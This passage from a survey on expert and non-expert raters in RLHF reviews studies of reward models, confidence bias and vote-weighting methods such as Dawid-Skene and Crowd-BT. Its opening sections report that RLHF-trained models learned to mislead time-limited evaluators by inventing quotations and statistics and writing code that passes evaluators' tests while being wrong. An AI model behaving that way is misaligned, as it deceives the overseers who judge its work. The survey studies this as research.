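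Capable readers can become non-expert raters when their time is limited. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. In the reading task, each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces), and the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had read without a time limit. In the programming task, ten students who had used Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned a bonus for correct judgments.

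The team trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

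| Task | Wrong judgments, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time on a two-option question, which is worse than chance.

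Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort does not explain the change. The trained reading model invented quotations and statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. On one problem, its program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluators' tests found errors only in the untrained model's program.

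### A dispute over the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this experiment and argued that bugs may explain much of the effect. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, so for most questions the model's input left out the part containing the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the story. A model trained this way can do little except guess and make its guess sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

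They then fixed these problems, which also required a newer language model, and repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they put the truncation back into the new setup, accuracy fell sharply, but reward and accuracy no longer moved in opposite directions, so part of the improvement came from the other changes. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, truncation cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they doubted that this would explain most of the effect there.

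The original team defends both choices in a reply published with the critique. The team says that truncation is common in widely used training software, and that it withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read a long source. Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper mentions neither choice, and that judges in the earlier work the design drew on had other aids for checking an argument.

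The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but not the measurements of people. Human evaluators with limited time accepted 48% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers, whatever made those answers persuasive. The reward model without the story also fairly represents an extreme case, in which every label comes from someone who cannot check the answer. The experiment can't show how a mixed pool would have done, because Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' ability.

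### How reward models treat expressed uncertainty

If raters mark down hedged answers, reward models trained on their ratings should learn to do the same. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The prompts asked for the capital of a country, and the replies to be scored were only openings, such as "I think it's", with no answer. The average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for openings that stressed certainty and −1.86 for openings that expressed doubt. With Bradley-Terry scores, the gap between plain and doubtful openings would mean that raters choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, but this is not a reliable estimate, because incomplete replies like these are very unlike the text that reward models are trained on.

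The labels behind that reward model show a much weaker effect. Zhou and colleagues searched its four training datasets for expressions of doubt and certainty, and found doubt in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred doubtful texts 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones. They also preferred plain texts to emphatic ones, so the bias was against doubt rather than in favour of emphasis. Answer B to the screening question would benefit mainly because it lacks answer A's caveat.

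If "8% less often" means a split of 46 to 54, and a fifth of the raters were experts who ignored tone, the other raters chose the emphatic text about 55% of the time. At that rate, one expert among every ten raters would be enough to put the correct answer first. The 55% estimate could be too low for conflict pairs, because it averages over long texts in which a single "perhaps" may hardly matter. It could also be too high, because the doubtful texts may have been worse in other ways.

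In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test by comparing identical answers with different confidence scores. They took answer pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and appended a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of each answer and a low one (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence one, even when the answer was the worse of its original pair. When the better answer had the low confidence score and the worse answer had the high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often. The test does not separate a reward for confidence from a penalty for doubt, so its results are consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that answers lose points for expressing doubt.

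Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training to

score + 2 × (score − running average) × (stated confidence − 0.5),

where the score ignores the confidence line and confidence runs from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 1 point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points. If it scores 1 point below average, the same statement costs 0.8 points. Both methods brought the stated confidence closer to the models' actual accuracy on six sets of questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, the first method reduced the average gap between the two by 6.44 points for one model and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

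Neither method needs correct answers, which makes both inexpensive. But both treat the existing preferences as the measure of quality, which limits what they can fix. If most raters chose the 99% answer to the screening question, the first method would train the reward model to prefer that answer with high confidence.

RLHF may not always increase a model's confidence. In a more recent experiment, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*) trained a small Llama model against a newer reward model, and the Llama model's stated confidence and accuracy did not change. When they added a penalty for long answers, the answers became shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. They argue that undesirable features of answers tend to occur together, so training that suppresses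 one pushes the model toward another. Meta had already trained the starting model on preferences, so it may have been confident from the outset, whereas Leng and colleagues began with models without this training.

### Scoring preference and correctness separately

A reward model that predicts people's choices well may still be poor at finding correct answers. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that Frick, Li and colleagues introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), therefore tests the two abilities on separate data. According to their announcement, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the preference data has 16,038 pairs with votes from Chatbot Arena users, and the correctness data has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that can be checked. *S2J* (2025), a paper on models that judge answers, lists GPQA and collections of mathematics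 and programming problems among the sources of these prompts.

With 32 answers to a prompt, researchers can test whether the highest-scoring answer is correct, which is what matters for best-of-N. But the preference and correctness parts use different prompts, so a reward model may do worse on correctness because those questions are harder. Even if it scores equally on both parts, it may have chosen the wrong answer in many pairs where preference and correctness conflict. In *WildReward* (2026), for example, an older reward model with 20 billion parameters scores 61.0% on the preference part and 63.0% on the correctness part, but readers can't tell from these scores how often the preferred answer was wrong.

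Frick and colleagues also trained language models with different reward models to find out which benchmark scores predict the quality of the resulting models. They measured quality by votes on a crowdsourced platform. A benchmark score that predicts these votes therefore predicts whether users will like a model, which is different from whether its answers are true.

*WildReward* provides some evidence in favour of ordinary users as raters. It trained reward models on users' responses to answers in real conversations, without labelled pairs. The models did well on the correctness part of PPE, and on hard pairs that test whether a reward model can choose the factual answer despite distracting differences in style and length. One possible reason is that a user who runs the code or follows the instructions in an answer finds out whether the answer works, even if they could not have judged it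 by reading. Such a user counts as an expert rater on that question because they can verify the answer.

The kinds of errors in a benchmark also affect how well reward models appear to do. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes a factuality test whose wrong answers are either mistakes that models made on their own or mistakes they were told to make. The unprompted mistakes were harder for reward models to detect. The test's designers accepted a label as correct when two language models agreed on it, and discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. The discarded items probably include many that only an expert could settle, so the test may overstate how well reward models judge difficult facts.

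### Experts and style

Experts also respond to features other than correctness. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (August 2026), Hou, Daumé and colleagues analysed researchers' choices between answers to scientific questions, where both answers cited sources that the raters could open. The choices came from two datasets, SciArena (12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers) and ResearchQA (169 comparisons by 31 annotators with PhD-level training). For each feature, they estimated how much an answer's chance of being chosen changes when its lead over the other answer on that feature grows by one standard deviation.

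| Feature of the answer | SciArena researchers | ResearchQA annotators |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| More citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Citations that do not match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 points |
| Greater length | −1.2 points (not significant) | +21.4 points |

The penalty for mismatched citations is what one would hope for from raters who check citations. By contrast, the crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' study often preferred answers with dead links. The four language models that Hou and colleagues tested as judges had no access to the sources and did not penalize mismatched citations as strongly.

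It is hard to tell whether the 21.4 points for length in ResearchQA mean that style sways experts too. All the ResearchQA comparisons are between answers from the same two models, so length may partly indicate which model wrote an answer. A longer answer may also cover more of what the rater needed. In the far larger SciArena dataset, length had no significant effect. The results are correlations, and neither dataset includes non-expert raters, so they cannot show whether experts are less susceptible to style than other people.

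### Where non-experts do well

There is little direct evidence that non-experts match experts, but on some tasks one would expect them to. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers' rates for contradictions, irrelevant material and formatting faults were within five percentage points of the authors' rates, whatever the style of the answer. These faults are visible on the page and were fairly rare. On Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, raters agreed with researchers slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

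Non-experts can also do well when tone is a reliable guide. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, participants saw answers to questions about obscure capital cities, which few of them could have known, and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. When the answers expressed certainty only if they were right and doubt only if they were wrong, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. A second group saw five confident wrong answers among its first 20 questions. Its success rate was 76% on those questions and only 86% on later ones, although tone had become reliable again. Following tone is sensible for someone who cannot check the answer, as long as the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If training teaches a model to sound confident whether or not it is right, the same raters become much less accurate.

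### Labels that are unreliable for other reasons

Some labels would be unreliable even if every rater could check every claim. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels in Anthropic's public preference data with those of eight highly rated reward models. All eight models disagreed with the human label on 7% of the pairs, and only one to three agreed with it on another 19%. The team then had three people re-judge 160 of the pairs and explain their choices.

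From these explanations, Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability. Where all eight reward models and a majority of the new annotators contradicted the original label, the most common source was a clear labelling mistake (64% of cases). Where the new annotators disagreed among themselves, the main sources were different thresholds for what counts as good enough (37%), different criteria (29%) and requests that were a matter of taste (28%). The last two sources concern pairs in which both answers were bad. Of the pairs the new annotators put in this category, both answers contained harmful suggestions in 39% and misinformation or irrelevant material in 36%.

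The original format forced raters to choose one of two answers, even when both were factually wrong. If both answers state a false dose, even a pharmacist's label can't identify a correct one, but the Bradley-Terry loss still treats the label as a preference for one over the other. Letting raters reject both answers would keep these forced choices from affecting the reward.

The reward models gave little or no support to 26% of the labels, but this figure doesn't measure how many labels are factually wrong, because reward models also learn from preferences and may share the raters' biases. Leng and colleagues found that one of the eight, ArmoRM, favours answers that state high confidence.

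### The missing comparison

The most direct way to measure the damage from pooling would be to train otherwise identical reward models on expert labels, non-expert labels and a mixture of the two, all for the same answer pairs, and test them on conflict pairs with known answers. A limited search in October 2026 found no such study. MultiPref, which has labels from both crowdworkers and experts, could supply the pairs.

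The closest design the search found is in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), which keeps the prompts and answers from a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons and replaces the human labels with a language model's. The two sets of labels agree on 68% of the pairs. Because the pairs stay the same, any difference between models trained on the two sets must come from the labels. But the paper compares people with a machine, rather than people who can check an answer with people who cannot. One of its test sets is called "Expert" because its prompts are difficult, but the users who voted on them may not have been able to verify the answers.

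## Weighting votes when each rater's accuracy is known

If pooling fails because it counts informed and uninformed labels equally, an obvious remedy is to give informed labels more weight. The weights are easiest to work out when several raters label the same pair and the developer knows each rater's accuracy. Developers rarely know this, and estimating it is a separate problem, but this case shows the most a developer could learn from the votes.

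### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about majority votes between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of picking the correct option, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the majority becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 68% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

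The theorem also runs backwards. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority worse, and its accuracy approaches zero. The non-experts in the 20/80 pool picked the correct answer to a conflict pair 35% of the time. The majority of five of them, voting independently, is right with probability

10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² + 5 × 0.35⁴ × 0.65 + 0.35⁵ = 0.235,

or about 23.5%. With 101 of them, the majority is right about once in a thousand pairs.

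### Deriving the best weights

Equal votes also waste information when raters differ in accuracy. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider a group of two people who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. Following one of the best two gives 90% accuracy, while a simple majority gives only 87.7%. A better rule, which is right 92.7% of the time, lets the best two decide when they agree and leaves the decision to the other three when they don't.

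Bayes' rule gives the best weights for any such group. Suppose that answers A and B are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. A rater with competence p votes for A with probability p if A is correct, and with probability 1 − p if B is correct. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds that A is correct by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. If the votes are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

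log-odds that A is correct = (sum of log(p/(1 − p)) over votes for A) − (the same sum over votes for B).

The group should choose A when the total is positive. No other rule can be right more often, because this one always picks the answer that the votes make more probable. If one answer was more likely before the vote, its log-odds count once in the total, like one more rater's vote.

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley had proved it independently in 1979, and he and Grofman later learned that engineers already knew the mathematics from work on pattern recognition and automata. Shapley and Grofman were surprised that a person's weight depends only on that person's competence, however large or able the rest of the group is.

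### An expert against eight non-experts

An expert who is right 95% of the time has a weight of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. A non-expert who is right 60% of the time has a weight of log(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. If the expert picks answer A and seven non-experts all pick B, A is still slightly more likely to be correct, at 53%. An eighth vote for B makes B more likely, at 57%. Only the difference between the non-experts' vote counts matters, so a 14 to 6 split in favour of B provides as much evidence as eight unanimous votes for B.

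Eight non-experts rarely all agree, so the expert nearly always decides. In this group of nine, a simple majority would be right 81.5% of the time. The expert alone would be right 95% of the time, and the optimal weights raise that by only 0.02 percentage points. Matching the expert's accuracy by majority vote would take about 65 independent non-experts.

On very hard questions the gap is smaller. The rough GPQA estimates of 77% for experts and 56% for non-experts give weights of 1.21 and 0.24, so five unanimous non-experts almost balance one expert. The weight rises steeply as competence approaches 100%, from 4.60 at 99% to infinity at 100%, so a perfect score on a short test is a dangerous basis for a weight.

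### Zero and negative weights

A rater who is right half the time has a weight of log(1), or zero. Their vote is equally likely whichever answer is correct, so it should not affect the total. Below 50% the weight is negative, and a rater who is right 35% of the time has a weight of −0.62. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out that when there are only two options, someone who is consistently wrong is useful, because the opposite of their answer is consistently right. Reversing the votes of five independent raters who are each right 35% of the time would make their majority right 76.5% of the time.

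This does not make the non-experts' votes useful on conflict pairs, where they are right 35% of the time. A developer who knew that a pair was a conflict pair would already know that the less confident answer was correct. Among all pairs where one answer sounds firmer, these non-experts pick the firmer one 65% of the time whether or not it is correct, so their votes should get a weight of zero once the developer takes tone into account.

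Negative weights could still help on a recognisable kind of question that most raters get wrong. If gold items showed that most raters misjudge the chance of disease after a positive test, a developer could reverse their votes on new questions of that kind. This would do harm if the new questions were easier and the raters got them right.

### Votes that repeat one another

Raters who never communicate can still cast correlated votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes these correlations to common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of looking at a question. In a preference dataset, an answer's confident tone can be a common cause.

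Suppose the eight non-experts who opposed the expert all judged by tone alone, and tone points to the correct answer 60% of the time. Each has a competence of 60%, so the formula gives them a combined weight of 3.24, enough to outvote the expert. But once we know one of their votes, the other seven add no information. Shapley and Grofman propose dividing correlated voters into blocs and weighting each bloc as one voter. Here the eight non-experts form one bloc with a competence of 60% and a weight of 0.41. The expert's answer is then 93% likely to be correct, compared with 43% if we treat the eight votes as independent.

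Most groups fall somewhere between full independence and a perfect bloc. A common correction replaces the number of raters n with an effective number,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors. The article *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives the formula for human experts, as the number of independent experts who would be equally informative. Multiplying the effective number by 0.41 gives an approximate combined weight for the eight.

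| Correlation between errors | Effective number of votes | Combined weight of the eight | Chance that the lone expert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3.24 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 1.35 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 93% |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.14 or more, no number of unanimous non-experts could outvote this expert.

How well the correction works depends on how the raters' errors coincide. Take 101 non-experts from the 20/80 pool and suppose the more confident answer is correct in 70% of pairs. Each rater is then right 56% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors is only about 0.08. In a typical vote, 66 choose the confident answer and 35 choose the other. The uncorrected formula gives the confident answer a 99.9% chance of being correct, but the true figure is 70% because the votes carry no information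 beyond which answer sounds more confident. The corrected weight gives almost exactly 70%. More raters would not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a jury theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann in which the accuracy of a large majority approaches the share of cases where the circumstances do not mislead, which is 70% here.

The same correction fails in another case. Suppose that the eight non-experts all follow tone together on 20% of pairs and vote independently on the rest, with 60% competence either way. The correlation is 0.2, so the table gives a unanimous vote a weight of 1.35. But nearly all unanimous votes come from the pairs where everyone followed tone. Applying Bayes' rule directly gives a weight of

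log( (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6⁸) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.4⁸) ) = 0.51.

Even the corrected formula therefore overstates the evidence by a factor of more than two and a half.

### Measured correlations

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences for whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

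Weighting the models by accuracy raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%. This is weak evidence against weighting experts more heavily than non-experts, because the models' individual accuracies all lay between 64% and 72%, so their weights would have been similar.

Kohli also estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. Human raters may therefore be less correlated than models, but the estimate uses labels drawn at random from each item's label totals and doesn't track individual raters. It also treats the majority label as correct, so a mistake that most people make doesn't count as an error.

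A group with a higher effective number of independent votes can still have a less accurate majority. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared groups of model judges on 400 pairs of answers with trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies were worth 1.4 independent votes, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed group of eleven models was worth 3.8 votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time because many of its members were weaker.

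Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to look for shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. On eight outside datasets on factual accuracy, their method chose a plain majority every time. For expert and non-expert raters, the trusted examples would need to include conflict pairs to reveal the shared error that matters most.

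### From weighted votes to soft labels

A weighted vote measures how strong the evidence is as well as which answer it favours. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show that under independence and equal starting odds, raising e to the power of the weighted total gives the odds of being right. If L is the total in favour of answer A, the probability that A is correct is therefore q = σ(L), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. A developer can train the reward model on q as a soft label, a target between 0 and 1 that replaces the all-or-nothing record of a choice. The loss for the pair becomes

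loss = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d),

where d is A's lead in score. It is smallest when d equals L, so the fitted lead is the weighted total itself.

Suppose one expert picks the correct answer to the screening question, 9%, and three non-experts pick 99%. With equal weights, the correct answer gets a quarter of the votes and scores 1.10 points lower than the wrong one. With the weights above, its total is 2.94 − 3 × 0.41, or 1.73, so the soft label is 85% and the correct answer scores 1.73 points higher.

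A soft label measures confidence that an answer is correct, not how much better it is. The correct answer gets the same score lead over one with a wrong date as over one recommending a fatal dose if the raters provide equally strong evidence against each. Counting correlated votes as independent also inflates the lead. For the 101 tone-followers, training on the uncorrected total would teach the reward model to assign a lead of 7.5 points when the evidence supports 0.85. Training that weights answers by e^(score/τ) would then amplify that error.

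When a pair has only one rater, that rater's vote decides which answer is favoured as long as its weight is positive, whether the rater is an expert or barely better than chance. If a non-expert with 60% competence labels the screening question and picks the wrong answer, the soft label gives that answer a probability of 60%, with no other vote to offset it. Most comparisons in the early OpenAI projects had only one rater, whereas datasets such as MultiPref have several votes per pair to weight.

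Knowing a lone rater's competence can still help indirectly, because a reward model learns from many similar pairs at once. Suppose each pair in the 20/80 pool gets one rater, and the developer converts experts' choices into soft labels of 95% and non-experts' into soft labels of 56%. The average target for the correct answer on conflict pairs then rises from 47% to 57%. This gain depends on the reward model detecting what the correct answers have in common, and on the developer having another way to learn each rater's competence.

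### The objection to unequal say

The expert in these examples has seven times the weight of a non-expert, which may seem unfair. Political philosophers have a similar debate about epistocracy, or rule by the competent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others but rejects giving them power for that reason. He argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could rightly object to being ruled by them. Another view is that excluding people from democratic decisions is unfair even when their incompetence is beyond doubt.

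On a factual question, a vote's weight reflects how much the vote changes the odds that an answer is correct, not the standing of the person who cast it. Giving mistaken votes more influence would only leave the model's users with a worse answer. Each weight applies to just one kind of question, so the same person might have a weight of 2.94 on heart drugs and 0.41 on tax law.

That reply fails when there is no correct answer. A rater who likes short answers has no probability of being right about length, so the formula can't be applied. Shapley and Grofman exclude cases where people's preferences differ so much that they cannot agree on a standard even in principle. They suggest that where no correct choice exists, it could be defined as whatever the majority of a very large population would choose. But for matters of taste, this would give the largest weights to people with conventional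 tastes and a negative weight to someone who usually disagreed with the majority, so that their vote counted in favour of what they disliked.

Many labels reflect both factual correctness and taste. If an expert's vote counts seven times as much as a non-expert's because the expert judges facts more accurately, it also counts seven times as much when the expert simply prefers the longer of two correct answers. To avoid this, a developer could ask raters about correctness separately, as Coyne proposes, and apply the weights only to that label.

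Estlund's worry also applies when a developer uses credentials in place of measured competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise says that voters without a university education might be just as competent as those with one, so excluding them could make the group's decisions worse. To give a rater a weight of 2.94 on the screening question, the developer needs evidence that the rater gets questions of that kind right 95% of the time.

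## Estimating rater skill without an answer key

A developer who has no answer key can learn about raters' competence by comparing their votes. If errors are independent, good raters agree more often than poor ones do. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time agree 82% of the time, because they are both right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%. Two raters who are each right 60% of the time agree only 52% of the time, and one rater of each kind 58%. With enough of these agreement rates, the developer can estimate each rater's accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They applied it to patient records, where the people compiling a record make mistakes and the patient's true response may be unknown.

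### The Dawid-Skene method

With two answers, A and B, each rater j has two accuracies: a_j, the chance of choosing A when A is correct, and b_j, the chance of choosing B when B is correct. Keeping them separate allows for raters who favour whichever answer comes first. Let y_ij be 1 if rater j chose A on pair i and 0 if they chose B, let q_i be the current estimate of the probability that A is correct on pair i, and let π be the share of pairs on which A is correct. The method works as follows.

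1. Take the majority's choice on each pair as a provisional label, so that q_i is 1 or 0.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracies by comparing their choices with the provisional labels: a_j = Σ q_i y_ij / Σ q_i and b_j = Σ (1 − q_i)(1 − y_ij) / Σ (1 − q_i), summing over the pairs the rater labelled. Set π to the average of the q_i.
3. Recompute the labels from the new accuracies: q_i = πP_i / (πP_i + (1 − π)Q_i). Here P_i is the probability of the votes on pair i if A is correct, which is the product of a_j for every rater who chose A and 1 − a_j for every rater who chose B. Q_i is the probability of the same votes if B is correct, the product of 1 − b_j for those who chose A and b_j for those who chose B.
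4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) gives these two-option formulas as part of a method for training a classifier on the readings of radiologists who disagree. If each rater is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, and π is one half, step 3 amounts to a vote with the same log-odds weights used when accuracies are known. The procedure is a form of expectation-maximization (EM), and each round raises the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the votes raters cast. Raykar and colleagues warn that it may stop at a local maximum and suggest trying several starting points.

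This works well for Shapley and Grofman's group of two raters with 90% accuracy and three with 60%. In a large dataset with independent errors, the better raters agree with the majority 85.6% of the time and the weaker ones 68.1%. These rates are the first estimates of the raters' accuracy. They are crude, but the weights based on them already reproduce the best rule for this group. The next round gives 88.0% and 62.2%, and further rounds approach the true values. The final labels are as reliable as if the developer had known each rater's accuracy from the start.

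### When the non-experts make the same mistakes

In that group, the weaker raters' mistakes coincided only by chance. Now suppose that two experts and three non-experts label 100 pairs. All five choose the correct answer on 60 of them. On the other 40, the conflict pairs, both experts choose the correct answer and all three non-experts choose the confident wrong one. The non-experts are again right 60% of the time, but now they all make the same errors.

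The majority vote matches the non-experts on all 100 pairs. When the method uses those labels to estimate one accuracy per rater, each non-expert scores 100% and each expert 60%. The non-experts therefore get unlimited weight and the experts get 0.41 each, so the labels stay the same and the method stops. Its estimated accuracies are the exact reverse of the true ones. Raykar and colleagues use a similar situation, in which novices who share a mistake outvote the one true expert, to argue for estimating accuracies instead of counting votes, but estimating accuracies from the votes does not help in this example.

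A better starting point does not solve the problem either, because the wrong solution has the higher likelihood. A rater whom the model treats as perfect fits without cost. A rater who matches the labels on 60 pairs and contradicts them on 40 lowers the log-likelihood by

−(60 log 0.6 + 40 log 0.4) = 67.3.

If the non-experts are right, the two experts fit badly, which lowers the log-likelihood by about 135 units. If the experts are right, the three non-experts fit badly, which lowers it by about 202. The votes are therefore about 10²⁹ times more probable under the wrong solution. The method stays at the correct solution if it starts from the experts' choices, but a developer who compared the two solutions by likelihood would discard the correct one. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, the gap would grow from 67 to 673 units.

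The method treated agreement as accuracy because it assumes that raters err independently. Under that assumption, two people would be very unlikely to make the same 40 mistakes, and three people even less likely. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that independence does not hold in general, but they give a harmless example, in which radiologists' correct labels coincide because almost all of them recognise an advanced cancer.

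### Allowing for difficult questions

One possible repair is to let accuracy depend on the question. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, do this with a model known as GLAD, which they developed for labelling images. It sets the chance that rater j is right on item i to

σ( ability_j × easiness_i ),

where easiness is never negative. On very easy items all competent raters are right, and on very hard ones everyone is close to 50%. A mistake on a hard item therefore counts less against a rater than a mistake on an easy one.

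In the five-rater example, GLAD can treat the 40 disputed pairs as so hard that the raters who got them wrong were guessing. Each wrong vote then lowers the log-likelihood by log 2, or 0.69. The total reduction is 2 × 40 × 0.69, or 55 log units, if the non-experts are right, and 83 if the experts are right. Allowing for difficulty narrows the gap, but GLAD still favors the non-experts' answers because it assumes that hard questions make people guess and never mislead them.

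Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, use a more flexible formula from educational testing:

chance of being right = λ + (1 − λ) σ( δ × (ability − difficulty) ).

Here λ is the chance of guessing correctly and δ measures how sharply the item separates able raters from weak ones. They tested it on thousands of dental X-rays, each read by the same five dentists, and on pairs of sentences judged by online workers. The Dawid-Skene model failed their tests of fit, which compare real votes with votes simulated from the fitted model. Only models that included both item difficulty and two accuracies per rater passed.

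Without the guessing term, this formula can represent a misleading question, meaning one that weaker raters nearly always get wrong. It then fits both solutions perfectly for the five raters.

| Model | Cost if the non-experts are right | Cost if the experts are right |
|---|---|---|
| One accuracy per rater | 135 | 202 |
| GLAD | 55 | 83 |
| Ability minus difficulty, no guessing | 0 | 0 |

Under the more realistic model, the votes no longer favour the non-experts, but they don't favour the experts either. Choosing between the two solutions requires assumptions about which abilities and difficulties are likely.

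Han and colleagues discuss another ambiguity. Reversing every label and replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p does not change the probability of the votes. The likelihood therefore has one peak where raters try to be right and another where they are systematically wrong. Han and colleagues remove the second peak by requiring raters to do better than chance. This requirement does not rule out the failure above, because there the method estimates that all five raters are at least 60% accurate.

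### Rankings with reversed votes

Preference labels compare answers that may each appear in several pairs, and Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, use this structure in a method called Crowd-BT. It extends the Bradley-Terry model by giving each rater k a probability η_k of agreeing with the true order of two items:

P(k prefers A to B) = η_k σ( s_A − s_B ) + (1 − η_k) σ( s_B − s_A ),

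where s is an item's score. At η = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At η = 0.5 the probability is always one half, so the rater's votes have no effect on the scores. At η = 0 every vote counts in reverse. The method alternates between fitting the scores and fitting each η. Because the scores connect all the comparisons, it can estimate the skill of raters who never labelled the same pair.

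Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT in simulations with 100 items, 100 raters and 4,000 votes. The table shows the share of item pairs that each method ranked correctly, for raters of different average quality η. One version of Crowd-BT initially treated all raters as reliable, and the other set each rater's initial reliability from their results on five gold items.

| Average η | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, trusting everyone | Crowd-BT, five gold items |
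|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

When most raters were poor, the version that treated every rater as reliable did worse than ignoring skill. Five gold items per rater were enough to correct the reversed ranking. That is too few to measure a rater's accuracy precisely, but enough to show which of two opposite solutions to start from.

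The gain was smaller with real raters. The team asked 624 online workers which of two passages was harder to read and collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents. Crowd-BT ranked 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for ordinary Bradley-Terry. Worker quality was already high on this task, and Crowd-BT rated about half of the workers as perfect. Neither test covers raters who are right on most pairs but make the same errors on conflict pairs, and a single η per rater cannot describe such raters.

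### Crowd-PrefRL

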